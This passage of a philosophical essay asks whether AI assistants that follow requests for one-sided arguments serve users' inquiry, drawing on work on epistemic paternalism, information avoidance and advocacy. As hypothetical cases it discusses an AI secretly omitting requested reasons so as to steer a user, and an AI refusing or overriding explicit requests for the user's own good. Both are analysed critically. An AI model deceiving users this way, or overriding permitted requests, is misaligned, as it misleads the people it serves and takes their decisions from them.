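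Providers might still be good at such inferences. Railton predicts, tentatively, that people usually judge their own interests better than others do, because they learn by trial and error. Lonnie happens to drink some 7-Up, feels better, and after a few more trips wants clear drinks whenever he is ill. But this kind of learning requires feedback. A woman who takes a new job rarely finds out how things would have gone if she had stayed, so her experience will teach her little about whether one-sided lists help her choose. A company with millions of conversations could learn more than she can about how such lists affect people in general, though it would still know much less than she does about her marriage and savings.

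### People who would still rather not know

The reply also assumes that people who reflect will want to find things out. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, review a large body of evidence that people often don't. They count avoidance as "active" if a person knows the information is available and would avoid it even if it were free. A request to leave out contrary evidence usually fits this definition, since the user knows such evidence exists and could have it for free.

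In one experiment, 5% of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had a common type of herpes, and 16% did so for a type they considered more serious. In a survey of people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had taken a test never went back for the result, and nearly a quarter of this group said it was because they were afraid.

These people were acting out of fear rather than reflection, and some would probably have been glad if someone had talked them into going back. But Golman and colleagues think that avoiding information can be reasonable. They count the pleasure and distress people get from their beliefs as a legitimate part of their welfare, so a person at risk of a genetic disorder might sensibly prefer some happy years of not knowing. Ignorance can also help people act. Someone about to give an important speech may choose not to watch a video of his last one, in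 case it destroys his confidence. But people often misjudge how they will feel. Knowing the worst tends to cause less anxiety than suspecting it, and those with the most to gain from feedback are often the most likely to avoid it.

Case (b) is an easy example of ignorance that a user would endorse on reflection. The woman has signed and can't back out tonight, and in the morning she would still endorse her request for comfort. The reply therefore implies that the tool empowered her. The tool did help her, but it seems odd to call the help *epistemic* when she learned nothing from it.

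Case (a) is harder if she has turned down three good offers because every list of risks frightened her, and has calmly decided to read only the reasons in favor of this one. She then resembles Frankfurt's willing addict, who is delighted by the craving that moves him. Her plan may sensibly correct for a bias she knows she has, or it may be a rationalization, and reading only the reasons in favor can't help her tell which.

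The defender's best response is probably to count only reflective aims that concern finding things out. The tool in case (b) would then comfort the woman without empowering her epistemically, which seems right. The drawback is that the criterion is no longer based on whatever goal the user sets, since it puts learning above comfort even if she doesn't. This drawback is fairly small for a test of epistemic empowerment, because applying the test still doesn't require anyone to decide which beliefs are true.

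### Reflection can be steered

A person's conclusions on reflection depend partly on what she reflects about. If an assistant begins by asking the woman what she would regret never having tried, she may decide she wants courage, but if it begins by asking how many months she could pay the mortgage without a salary, she may decide she wants a sober comparison. Both questions are fair, and she would regard either conclusion as her own.

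The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that this problem affects every attempt to define empowerment. People want AI to help them achieve their goals without manipulating them, but their goals are partly unsettled and open to influence. Byrnes knows of no principled way to separate good influence, which people call "counsel", from manipulation. He thinks people intuitively consider an action their own if it traces back to their free will and not to someone else's. But every desire has earlier causes, so he concludes that this intuition doesn't match anything in the real world.

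He considers several ways to replace it. One is to compare what a person wants after talking to an AI with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but then a true and useful fact would count as manipulation whenever it changed her mind. Another is to require that the AI not aim at any particular change in her views, but an AI can hardly explain something difficult without aiming for her to understand it.

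The option closest to the reflective reply uses as its standard what a person would conclude if she had unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. The AI counsels her if it moves her toward that conclusion and manipulates her if it moves her away. Byrnes considers this worth exploring, but he doubts that such reflection has a well-defined result or that it would lead everyone to true beliefs. He also has no idea how to train the kind of AI he studies to aim at that conclusion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries in *On the limits of idealized values* that a person's hypothetical selves can't tell her what to value unless she chooses to let them.

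Byrnes sets a very high standard because he wants a definition that could restrain AI systems far more capable than people. For a list about a start-up, a rougher standard may be enough, such as what the woman would ask for after ten minutes' thought and an explanation of how the AI picks its reasons. Providers can steer typed requests too, by displaying suggested prompts beside the text box. But steering is much harder to detect when it affects what she would have concluded, because there is no record of that conclusion as there is of a typed request.

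### Letting the user state her own aim

Most of these difficulties shrink if the user states her reflective aim herself. She could do this before, during or after the conversation.

A provider could ask her a month later whether the list had served her well. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest similar surveys, including questions that ask users how much of their time on a platform they regret. In case (b) she would know whether the list helped her sleep, and in case (c) whether it helped persuade her husband. In case (a) she would know only how the job was going. If the start-up was thriving, she would probably give the list some of the credit, although it would have been just as favorable to a failing company. Approval in hindsight can also result from the influence she is supposed to be judging. Byrnes gives the extreme example of a brainwashed person, who is by definition happy about it afterward.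 The provider could improve the review by first showing her the reasons left out of the list, but the review could still help only with her next decision.

She could give a standing instruction earlier. In January, with no job offer in sight, she might write in her settings, "When I'm making a big decision, always give me the case against, even if I tell you not to." Some platforms similarly let users add break reminders to their feeds, which in Kleinberg and colleagues' model help most when the content is very moreish. The instruction would do what she wanted in case (a), and in case (c) it would give her a useful preview of her husband's objections. In case (b), she would get a list of everything that could go wrong at three in the morning, unless the AI worked out that she had already decided, which brings back the problem of inference.

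It is also unclear why her January instruction should override tonight's. She may have written it in a bad mood after buying the wrong car, and she may know more now. A sensible compromise would let her cancel the January instruction, but only in her settings, so that the decision stays hers and she has a minute to think first.

The simplest fix is for the AI to ask, "Are you still deciding, or have you made up your mind?" If she has signed, it gives her the list. If she has to persuade her husband, it gives her the list and offers to add his likely objections. If she is still deciding, it explains how little a one-sided list can tell her and offers to cover both sides. *Who's in Charge?* proposes similar periodic check-ins. She can answer the question in a few seconds, and the AI then serves an aim she has stated.

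She may answer wrongly if she has persuaded herself that she has already decided. The provider also keeps some influence, because it chooses when the question appears and how to word it. It could limit this influence by publishing one wording and using it for every one-sided request.

Asking doesn't always rescue the reply, though. The woman might answer, "Still deciding. I know the list is one-sided, and I want it anyway." She is now informed about her request and reasonably calm, so the defender has little basis to claim that her real aim is something else. A tool that obeyed her would serve her reflective aim, but she would still learn almost nothing from the list about whether to take the job.

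## The reply that paternalism is worse

If the woman with the job offer knowingly insists on a one-sided list while she is still deciding, a defender of the user-direction criterion can stop arguing about her deeper aims and admit that an obedient AI will leave her badly informed. The defender can still reply that the alternatives are worse because they let a company decide what an adult reads about her own life. This reply rejects premise 5, the claim that some stricter test would avoid the criterion's mistake without doing users greater harm.

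### Judges, juries and unwanted facts

Epistemic paternalism is interfering with a person's inquiry, without her consent, to improve her beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in a 1991 article, but defined it more narrowly. On his account, someone who controls the evidence on a question may sometimes withhold part of it if this makes the person deciding more likely to reach the truth. A judge does this when she keeps a defendant's past crimes from a jury that would give them too much weight.

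An AI that added a risk to the woman's list would be supplying evidence, so it wouldn't be paternalistic in Goldman's sense. Jackson argues in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?* that this definition is too narrow. Telling a patient a diagnosis she has asked not to hear can also be epistemic paternalism, and so can deceiving someone or changing the order in which she sees the evidence. But Jackson suggests that the interference must be intentional and significant, so a neighbor who tells people more than they wanted to know about his job probably isn't being paternalistic.

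Ahlstrom-Vij's *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013) is the best-known defense of the practice. He argues that people are prone to bias and overestimate how well they reason, so they see why others need help but decline it themselves. This applies well to one-sided requests, because a user who is sure she can see through a one-sided list has no reason to turn on a setting that would balance it.

Ahlstrom-Vij thinks interference is justified if it meets two conditions, which Bernal and Axtell (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, a later collection with the same title, call the burden-of-proof and alignment conditions:

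- **Burden of proof:** the person interfering has good reason to think it will improve at least one person's epistemic position and worsen nobody's.
- **Alignment:** moral and practical reasons also favor interfering, or at least don't count against it.

Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, objects that interference with a competent adult never meets the alignment condition, because the person's claim to decide whether anyone interferes with her is always a moral reason against it. That reason has to be weighed against the reasons for interfering, and Bullock thinks it will usually outweigh the value of knowledge for its own sake. She imagines someone who secretly plays physics lectures to a sleeping person with no interest in physics, and argues that the sleeper can rightly complain even if she learns quantum mechanics.

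A paternalist could answer that knowledge matters because it makes people's lives go better. Bullock replies that this turns epistemic paternalism into ordinary paternalism, which sometimes justifies keeping people ignorant. A doctor who cares only about a patient's wellbeing may have reason to give her a sugar pill and lie about it. An AI that acted only for the woman's wellbeing might likewise hide the risks from her in case (b), when she has signed and can't sleep, even if she asked to see them.

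Jackson's *Epistemic Paternalism, Epistemic Permissivism, and Standpoint Epistemology* also challenges the burden-of-proof condition, arguing that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one conclusion. A judge may withhold evidence because she expects jurors to misread it, when they would only have interpreted it differently from her and perhaps thought of a suspect she had missed. The woman's decision is probably like this, since two sensible people could agree about the equity and the mortgage and still disagree about whether she should take the job. A provider that steered her toward refusing it could rarely show that it had improved her beliefs. But this argument has little force against an AI that adds the missing evidence and leaves the conclusion to her. Jackson also allows that interference may be justified when it moves someone away from a view the evidence rules out,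 such as near certainty based on five hand-picked reasons.

### Why a provider is in a worse position than a judge

Unlike a judge, who knows exactly what question the jury has to answer, a provider usually has to guess what a user wants to know, and that can change as she reads. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, imagines a man in a library who overhears a stranger asking about the Vietnam War and hides an unreliable book before she reaches the shelf. This may not help her, because she may turn out to care most about a neighboring subject, for which the book is a good starting point. Asking her would have been collaboration rather than interference, and he could have helped her more that way.

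An intervention based on a wrong guess can bother many people while barely helping those it was meant for. Koralus cites research on warning labels for sugary drinks. The labels had only a small effect on people with poor self-control and a larger effect on other people, who disliked them. A list of risks might likewise annoy the woman in case (c), who needs a brief for her husband, while the woman in case (a) skips it.

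The provider may also be wrong about the facts, or its information may be out of date. Koralus gives the example of accepting whatever pension plan an employer offers by default. This was sensible when guaranteed pensions were common, but it became a poor strategy after financial conditions and pension rules changed and employees had to plan more for themselves. An AI's standard warning about start-ups could go out of date in the same way. If every user relies on the same model of how the world works, people have fewer chances to discover that it is wrong.

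These mistakes are more serious when a provider makes them than when a judge does, because the provider's policy can affect everyone who uses its model rather than one jury. McKenna argues in *Sophistry on Steroids?* that persuasive AI is worrying even if it persuades no better than people do, since a few powerful actors could come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments". If an assistant always chose the same objection to joining a start-up, that objection would become the one everybody knows, and people would have a reason to pay to influence it. Koralus notes that agencies already sell companies help with appearing in ChatGPT's answers. Tailoring the objections to each user would make them more varied, but then users couldn't compare what they had seen, and outsiders would find it harder to hold the provider to account.

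But a policy of always complying also affects everyone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends "nudges", which are ways of presenting choices that make people more likely to choose well, partly by arguing that they are unavoidable. Koralus disagrees, since many choices come out much the same however they are presented. He also thinks designing a choice to push people is different from leaving it alone. Sunstein's argument is especially weak for explicit requests, because the user has already said what she wants to see, but it is stronger for details she left open. If she asks for a list of reasons, the AI has to put one of them first, just as a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. Jackson counts harmless ordering of this kind among the few cases of epistemic paternalism that are easy to justify.

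The power to correct people for their own good could also attract people who want to misuse it, which is Simpson's worry about an apparatus for controlling information. Even Goldman accepted that this kind of paternalism is legitimate only within limits, which depend on who has control, how much they control and what rights citizens have. If a company trains its model to override instructions when doing so seems likely to benefit the user, a government or an advertiser would want to use that ability for its own purposes.

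Finally, unlike jurors, users can switch to another chatbot. Koralus asks who would buy an AI agent that confronted them with gruesome health warnings they disliked, unless the law allowed no other kind. If a refusal drives the woman to a chatbot that flatters everyone, she ends up worse off than if the first one had given her the list with a short caution. The policy would then fail Ahlstrom-Vij's burden-of-proof condition. This is mainly a reason to avoid refusals and lectures, because people seem to tolerate lighter additions. Leung and Urminsky's participants rated balanced answers as no less useful than narrow ones, although they hadn't told the AI to leave anything out.

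### Seven ways to answer her

An AI has more options than obeying or overruling the woman. Here are seven responses to "give me only the reasons this is right", roughly in order of how much they interfere:

| Response | What she gets | Is it paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | The reasons in favor | No |
| Comply and label the answer | The same list, with a note that it leaves out the reasons against | Barely, if at all |
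| Ask her purpose | A question, then whatever she chooses | No, if the AI accepts her answer |
| Add one contrary point | The list and, say, a warning that the equity may be worthless | Mildly |
| Balance the answer openly | Both sides, and a statement that the AI added one of them | Yes, unless she agreed to it earlier |
| Refuse | An explanation and no list | Only if the refusal is for her own good |
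| Balance the answer secretly | Something that only looks like the list she asked for | Yes, and it deceives her |

A label gives the woman information she already has, so it hardly interferes with her inquiry. It may be more useful in six months, when she finds the list in her chat history and has forgotten what she typed.

Asking the woman her purpose isn't paternalistic on Ahlstrom-Vij's definition, which covers only interference that doesn't consult the person. Jackson thinks this definition is too narrow, because someone could consult the woman, hear her say no and interfere anyway. Jackson thinks consent is what matters, so the AI has to act on the woman's answer as well as ask for it.

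Philosophers disagree about whether adding a contrary point can be paternalistic. Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), forbids compelling a person for his own good but considers that good a reason for "remonstrating with him, or reasoning with him, or persuading him". His rule allows a sentence about the equity, since it compels nobody. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone reasons can still be paternalistic if it is motivated by distrust of her judgment, conveys that distrust and intrudes on a matter that is hers to decide. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees that it can be objectionable but locates the wrong in going against the person's will. On that view, the woman's "only" matters because the same sentence would be unobjectionable if she had simply asked about the job.

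Bondy (2024) defends persuasion against Tsai, and Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, argues that offering people reasons on moral matters is an essential way of recognizing them as rational. A provider's rule that the AI add a contrary point to every list of this kind also gives this woman less cause to feel insulted than a friend's remark would, because the rule implies nothing about her judgment in particular. But the AI would still be showing her something she asked not to see.

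More interference doesn't always help more. The earlier reader who ignored the selection was 88% confident after five favorable facts, instead of about 51%. If the AI adds one contrary fact of equal strength, her confidence falls only to 84%. A label would lower it nearly to 51% if she took it fully into account, though readers seldom do. The contrary fact may therefore help mostly by making her think about the other side, which by itself more than halved the bias of Brenner's students.

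Open balancing interferes more, but the woman can still read the half she wanted and skip the rest. She may also have consented to it. Bernal and Axtell point out that jurors willingly accept a role in which others keep information from them. Similarly, if a user picks an assistant because its provider advertises that it always covers both sides, she has agreed to hear both. This argument is much weaker if every major assistant has the same policy, because then she had no alternative.

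Whether refusing belongs above open balancing is debatable. In case (b) the woman would probably rather get no answer at three in the morning than a list of everything that could go wrong. A refusal also need not be paternalistic. A speechwriter may decline to write a one-sided speech because he dislikes that kind of work, and he isn't interfering with anybody. A provider that refuses in order to protect its reputation for fairness is in a similar position, but one that refuses because the list she asked for would be bad for her has a paternalistic motive.

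### Why secret balancing deceives

An AI could secretly balance the list by leaving out the best reasons for taking the job. Everything on the list would be true, but the woman would reasonably believe it made the case she had asked for. The AI would be relying on that false belief to influence her.

Secret balancing would harm careful readers most. Suppose the AI considers ten facts of the kind used earlier, and seven favor the job. The woman started out undecided, and the full evidence should make her about 84% confident that the job is right. To cool her enthusiasm, the AI lists only three of the seven without telling her it has left any out. Because she asked for every favorable reason, she concludes that the other seven facts are unfavorable and ends up about 16% confident. Her reasoning would have been correct if the AI had done what she asked. A careless reader who took the three facts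 at face value would be 77% confident, much closer to the 84% that the full evidence supports.

The damage also extends to people who weren't deciding anything. The woman in case (c) would take a weak brief to her husband without knowing why it was weak. If users learned that an assistant sometimes did this, they could no longer tell how much to discount any list it gave them.

The user-direction criterion handles secret balancing well. The provider has secretly replaced the user's goal with its own, so the tool fails the criterion even if the provider meant well. A criterion based only on whether users' beliefs became more accurate might allow secret balancing whenever it worked.

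### Socratic questions

Koralus wants AI to avoid both obedience and nudging. He fears that nudging in every decision a person makes with an AI's help will become "autocomplete for life". He wants AI to work instead like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main questions about a subject and lets them reach their own answers.

This approach assumes that a question can change a person's mind while leaving the new view fully her own. Suppose someone thinks that knowledge is just justified true belief. A tutor asks about a man who looks at his watch at noon and sees that it shows noon, unaware that it has stopped. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but most people conclude that he doesn't know the time and revise their view of knowledge. Koralus thinks the revised view belongs to them whether they thought of the question themselves or got it from Socrates.

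He calls the aim of this process "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. A judgment is in equilibrium if the person would keep it whichever questions from a suitable range came up. This helps explain what is wrong with the list in case (a). The woman's confidence may not survive being asked how long she could pay the mortgage if the start-up failed, in which case it was never very secure. A tutor would ask her this before she signed. She might answer that her savings would last a year and accept the job anyway, and the tutor would still have done well, even if he thought she was making a mistake.

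The word "suitable" matters because nobody can consider every question. Someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't have to ask whether another table is having a better one. In case (b), the woman has signed and can't change anything tonight, so she can reasonably set aside whether another company would have suited her better.

Koralus admits that questions can be used to manipulate people. His example is a food delivery app that asks a hurried customer whether he has seen what is most popular in his area. He would have chosen fish and vegetables and stood by that choice on reflection, but fear of missing out makes him order something else. Koralus concludes that the AI must be trying to find the truth, and that users should own their systems and decide which communities' questions the systems use. That would address much of the worry about providers' power. But when a company runs the assistant,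 the company largely chooses the questions, and as in the woman's case earlier, a question about regret and one about the mortgage can lead her to different conclusions.

Unlike a philosophy student who has signed up for tutorials, the woman only asked for a list, so questioning her may be an imposition. On Mill's view, the AI may still question her, because a question doesn't compel her to do anything. If paternalism is wrong because it goes against her will, then it depends on the question. Asking "Are you still deciding?" helps the AI do what she wants. Asking "Have you thought about the mortgage?" gives her a reason against the job, and she asked for no reasons against it.

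How the AI asks matters too. She can easily ignore one question that comes after the list, but if the AI withholds the list until she answers, by the third evening she will type anything to get it. One optional question seems reasonable when someone may be about to leave her job, but it would be a nuisance if she wanted a birthday toast that mentioned only her sister's good points. Koralus argues for Socratic AI on philosophical grounds and reports no trial of whether people who are asked such questions make better decisions.

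### If every intervention is wrong

Even if the defender is right that a provider should do nothing but comply, the criterion could still be mistaken, because saying that a use of AI doesn't empower someone is different from saying that anyone should prevent it. A public library can lend a book of horoscopes to any adult who asks, and nobody has to believe that the book teaches astronomy. Likewise, the woman can be entitled to her list even though it doesn't help her find out whether to take the job. Premises 1 to 4 concern only whether the tool empowers her, so an argument against interfering with her doesn't count against them.

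The reply is more effective against premise 5, but how effective depends on how people use the stricter test. If regulators banned every tool that failed it, the test would lead to the paternalism the defender fears. But if researchers used it to compare products, or a provider used it to decide whether to advertise its chatbot as an aid to thinking, nobody would be interfering with the woman. The defender has a good argument against enforcing a stricter test on individual conversations, but hasn't yet given a reason not to have such a test.

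### When someone else bears the cost

The reply also assumes that the user is the one who will suffer if she is wrong. Suppose a father types, "Give me only the reasons to refuse chemotherapy for my daughter." His daughter's treatment isn't only his business, even if his beliefs are. According to Mill's harm principle, society may use power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others, and "his own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Dworkin points out in *Paternalism* that this is two principles. The first is that preventing harm to others sometimes justifies compulsion, and the second is that a person's own good never does. Only the second is about paternalism, and it doesn't protect the father's request, because an AI that added the case for treatment would be acting for his daughter's sake.

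The standard example of epistemic paternalism, a judge withholding evidence from jurors, is similar. Jackson observes that the judge cares mainly about convicting the guilty and freeing the innocent, and much less about whether the jurors hold true beliefs. The defendant has the most at stake. The example is therefore weak support for controlling what the woman reads about her own job, but it gives some support to interfering in the father's case.

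Many requests fall between the two. In *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, a later chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill assigns to the individual the part of life in which "it is chiefly the individual that is interested". The woman's husband will have to help pay the mortgage if the start-up fails, so her decision affects him too. But unlike a small child, he can argue with her and do his own research. Political opinions are harder to place, because every vote affects other people slightly. If slight effects were enough, a provider could correct almost any political belief under the harm principle, and the worries about error and abuse would apply again in full.

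Even in the father's case, the harm principle only makes interference permissible in principle. It doesn't show that the list would lead him to refuse treatment, or that the AI may secretly balance the list when it could openly add the other side. He may also have heard an oncologist's thorough case for chemotherapy that afternoon and want to hear the best case against it before he agrees.

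## The reply that one-sided argument can aid inquiry

The father who asks for the best case against chemotherapy after hearing an oncologist's case for it wants to hear both sides, so he isn't avoiding evidence. Courts work in a similar way, on the theory that a jury learns more when each lawyer argues as hard as possible. A defender of the user-direction criterion can therefore say that an undecided person may need a strong case for one side, and that an AI helps her think by writing it.

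This reply targets premise 3, that complying with one-sided requests makes it harder for some undecided users to find out what they want to know. Examples of people who benefit can't refute the premise, since it is only about some users, but they can show that the harm depends on the circumstances and that a test that rejected every one-sided answer would reject some useful ones.

### Why opponents may find more than neutral inquirers

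Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason* (2011), argue that human reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade each other and judge each other's arguments. If so, we would expect confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes. Someone trying to persuade a companion has little use for arguments against her own view, and her companion will readily provide them.

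Their best evidence comes from another puzzle by Peter Wason. Four cards show 4, E, 7 and K, and each has a number on one side and a letter on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people choose the E and the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. About 10% of people get this right alone, but in experiments where people worked in groups, 80% did. Transcripts show that most members changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them. In many group experiments on similar problems, nobody had the full answer at the start.

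People also reason better when they want to prove something wrong. In one version of the puzzle, the rule was a stereotype about a group, and more than half of the people it insulted chose the right cards, compared with under 20% of everyone else.

Mercier and Sperber conclude that bias can produce an efficient "division of cognitive labor". Each person looks for arguments on one side, which is less work than examining every side, and the others test those arguments. They say this requires people who disagree, share an interest in the truth, and are much more biased in producing arguments than in judging them. When people reason alone or with others who agree, nobody checks the arguments, and they tend to become more confident. An AI that supplies only supporting reasons, as the user asked, is much like a companion who already agrees.

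The card puzzle is also unusually favorable to groups because one member can prove the answer to the rest, whereas nobody can prove to the woman with the job offer that she should take it. The evolutionary claim is open to dispute too. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have begun as argument, but holds that people came to use it for reflection and for weighing consequences as well. The defender doesn't need to settle this, since the reply depends on how people reason now, not on how reasoning evolved.

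Economists have a different explanation, based on pay, for why advocates can be useful. The standard model is in *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole 1999). The following example is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose a council can raise a road's speed limit, lower it or leave it alone. It will change the limit only if it sees strong evidence for one change and none for the other. Looking for evidence on either side takes $100 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. The council can't observe effort, so it can only pay a bonus that depends on its final decision.

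Suppose the council hires one investigator and pays him a bonus if the limit changes. (If it paid him for leaving the limit alone, he would do nothing.) If he looks into one side, the limit changes 40% of the time. If he looks into both, it changes whenever he finds evidence on exactly one side, which happens 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. The second search costs him $100 and raises his chance of a bonus by only 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $1,250 to cover his cost. Now suppose the council hires two advocates instead and pays each a bonus if the limit moves her way. An advocate who does nothing never wins, and one who searches wins 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time, so a bonus of about $417 is enough. On average, the council pays the investigator $600, or the two advocates $200 in total.

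The investigator's two searches work against each other. The problem gets worse if he can search one side at a time, because once he has found evidence for raising the limit, looking for evidence against it can only lose him his bonus, so he stops. An advocate has no such reason to stop. *Partisan Advocates*, which extends the model to contracts that also reward people for the information they provide, likewise finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

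Neither explanation applies easily to a chatbot. Both depend on effort being limited, either because thinking through every side is tiring or because nobody will do it without a bonus. An AI can write a case for each side in a few extra seconds and needs no bonus. Mercier and Sperber add that each person in a discussion often knows things the others don't, but two copies of the same chatbot have the same information. The woman and her husband each know things the other may not, such as how bored she is at work and how worried he is about the mortgage. That is a good reason for them to argue with each other, but a weaker reason for her to get a one-sided list from an AI.

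### How stubborn members can help a group

Some philosophers of science make a broader claim, that a group may learn more when its members are a little too attached to their own views. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, tested this with a computer model. A group of three to eleven simulated agents tries to work out which of two slot-machine arms pays out more often. Arm B pays 50% of the time and arm A 49.9%. Each agent starts with random beliefs based on very little data. Then every round goes like this:

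1. Each agent pulls the arm she currently thinks is better 1,000 times.
2. All the agents report their results honestly to the whole group.
3. Each agent updates on her own results. She accepts someone else's with probability λ^*t*, where λ is how likely those results seemed to her beforehand and *t* measures how biased she is.

If *t* is 0, she accepts everything. If a result seemed 10% likely to her, she accepts it 56% of the time when *t* is 0.25 and 32% when it is 0.5.

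Every group in this model eventually agrees, but it may agree on the worse arm, A. After a run of bad luck with B, everyone can switch to A, and then nobody pulls B again to discover the mistake. Gabriel and O'Connor ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and found that groups with stronger bias settled on B more often. Agents who favored B took longer to give it up after misleading results, so the group kept testing both arms.

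Bias slowed agreement. All the unbiased groups had agreed within 10,000 rounds, while some of the most biased ones still hadn't after 30,000. Bias also helped only when the problem was hard. In an easier version, where A succeeded 47.5% of the time, nearly every unbiased group found the better arm.

Strong bias had the opposite effect. When Gabriel and O'Connor had agents throw out every result that seemed too unlikely, some who favored A never accepted the evidence that would have corrected them, and the group split permanently into two camps. So the difference between rarely accepting unwelcome evidence and never accepting it matters a great deal.

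"Bias" may also be too strong a word for what the model represents. Even an agent who is certain that B wins 50% of the time gives the most likely result, exactly 500 wins in 1,000 pulls, a probability of only about 2.5%. When *t* is 0.5, she accepts that result just 16% of the time, though it fits her beliefs perfectly. Part of the benefit therefore probably comes from agents listening less to everyone, which slows the spread of unlucky results. Gabriel and O'Connor note that groups whose members communicate less are also less likely to fail.

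More importantly, these agents resist other people's results, but they keep running their own tests and share everything they find. A user who asks only for favorable reasons runs no test and never sees the unfavorable reasons. Gabriel and O'Connor suggest a variant closer to her situation, in which agents seek out groupmates who test the arm they already prefer, but they leave that variant for others to study.

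Peters makes a similar case in *Illegitimate Values, Confirmation Bias, and Mandevillian Cognition in Science*, but by argument instead of simulation. ("Mandevillian" refers to Bernard Mandeville, who claimed in 1705 that private vices could benefit the public.) He imagines five scientists with four weeks to work out how life began, each attached to a different theory. If they all assess the five theories impartially, each may drop a theory at the first serious difficulty. If each defends her own theory, she will look harder for support and try to repair it before giving it up. The other four, who are good at finding flaws in views they don't share, will attack it. The group should therefore explore all five theories more deeply.

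Peters also retells the history of research on stomach ulcers. In the 1950s, scientists were choosing between two explanations, bacteria and excess acid. A well-known 1954 study examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, so most researchers abandoned the bacterial theory, which was correct. The study had used a stain that makes the bacteria hard to see, and researchers discovered the mistake only in the 1980s. A few more stubborn believers in bacteria might have saved decades, but stubbornness among believers in acid made things worse.

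Such benefits may also be fragile. The philosopher Kevin Zollman describes a model in which biased scientists outperform unbiased ones, but small changes in how the community is organized can take it "from being excellent to being abysmal".

Even if all this is right, it helps the defender less than it seems to. On Peters's account, most of the five scientists end the month arguing for a false theory, and their bias makes each of them a worse judge of her own work. The group gains because of what its other members do. A tool that made one scientist more stubborn might help science, but it wouldn't help her find out how life began, and the user-direction criterion is supposed to identify tools that empower the user. A defender could redefine empowerment as something that happens to communities, but she would then have to explain why the individual user should set the goal.

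### Four conditions, and a private chat

Opposed advocates help an inquiry only under certain conditions. Someone must argue the other side, and someone other than the advocates must weigh the arguments, or at least the advocates must be able to set their roles aside. Each side's evidence must reach the others, and the bias must be moderate enough that a good argument can still win. Cardiff University's *How should we live our intellectual lives* emphasizes the separate judge. It argues that very biased opponents end up further apart when they deliberate, and that open-minded judges, moderators or juries can often prevent this. Peters adds that the participants need roughly equal power and resources, and concedes that real science often falls short.

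A trial meets these conditions reasonably well. The woman in case (a), who is still deciding and has asked for "only the reasons this is right", does not:

| Condition | In a trial | In her chat |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent | The other side's lawyer | Nobody, on her instructions |
| A separate judge | A judge or jury | She judges a case she ordered for the side she leans toward |
| Shared evidence | Each side can present its own and question the other's | The reasons against stay out of the conversation |
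| Moderate bias | Jurors are supposed to keep an open mind | "Only" excludes every contrary reason |

The defender might object to the second row that the AI is the advocate, which leaves the woman free to be the judge. That fairly describes a user with no stake and no leaning. But even an impartial judge would have a problem if she sent the defense lawyer home before the trial. Brenner's readers who saw only one side had that problem, though they had no stake in the lawsuits.

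In case (c), where the woman has to persuade her husband, most of the conditions hold. He is a willing opponent, he can ask why the list doesn't mention the equity's real value, and he knows what she wants. If he asks an AI for the case against and they swap lists, they closely resemble Peters's group of scientists. They still lack a neutral judge, so a good deal depends on whether either of them is willing to concede.

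Some private users also meet the conditions, because they already have the other side's case somewhere they will look. A policy analyst who has spent a month on the case against a carbon tax, and asks for only the case in favor, has the opposing evidence in her notes. The father remembers the oncologist's explanation, though he may find it easier to reread the AI's list.

### Advocates come to believe their own side

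Good evidence supports keeping the advocate and the judge apart. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organizers announce a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, randomly assign teams to argue for or against it, and then give them 15 minutes to prepare.

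The researchers questioned them at the end of those 15 minutes, before anyone had spoken. Debaters arguing for a motion thought claims that favored it were 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They also rated their side's chance of winning at least half of the debates in other rooms 5.9 points higher than their opponents did, so they weren't just confident in their own speaking. The two groups' beliefs about the facts had been the same before the debaters knew their sides.

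An hour of debate didn't clearly bring the sides together. The gap in factual beliefs was 5.1 points afterward, but the change could be due to chance, and the gap in confidence didn't shrink. The debaters could list more arguments for the other side than before, so they had been listening. Raising the prize for an accurate answer from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect either. More experienced debaters were about half as biased about the facts, but just as biased about which side would win.

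Preparation seems to explain part of this. Debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence. Debaters apparently searched harder for arguments on their own side and then didn't correct for this, which is selection neglect applied to their own thinking.

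These effects are modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. If a third measure, donations to charity, is included, they are only about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. Fifteen minutes of preparation wouldn't make most people resign from a job. But the debaters all knew their sides had been assigned at random, so the assignment was no evidence of which side was right. This was in one way even clearer to them than to a user who asks for a one-sided list, yet knowing it didn't fully protect them from the effect.

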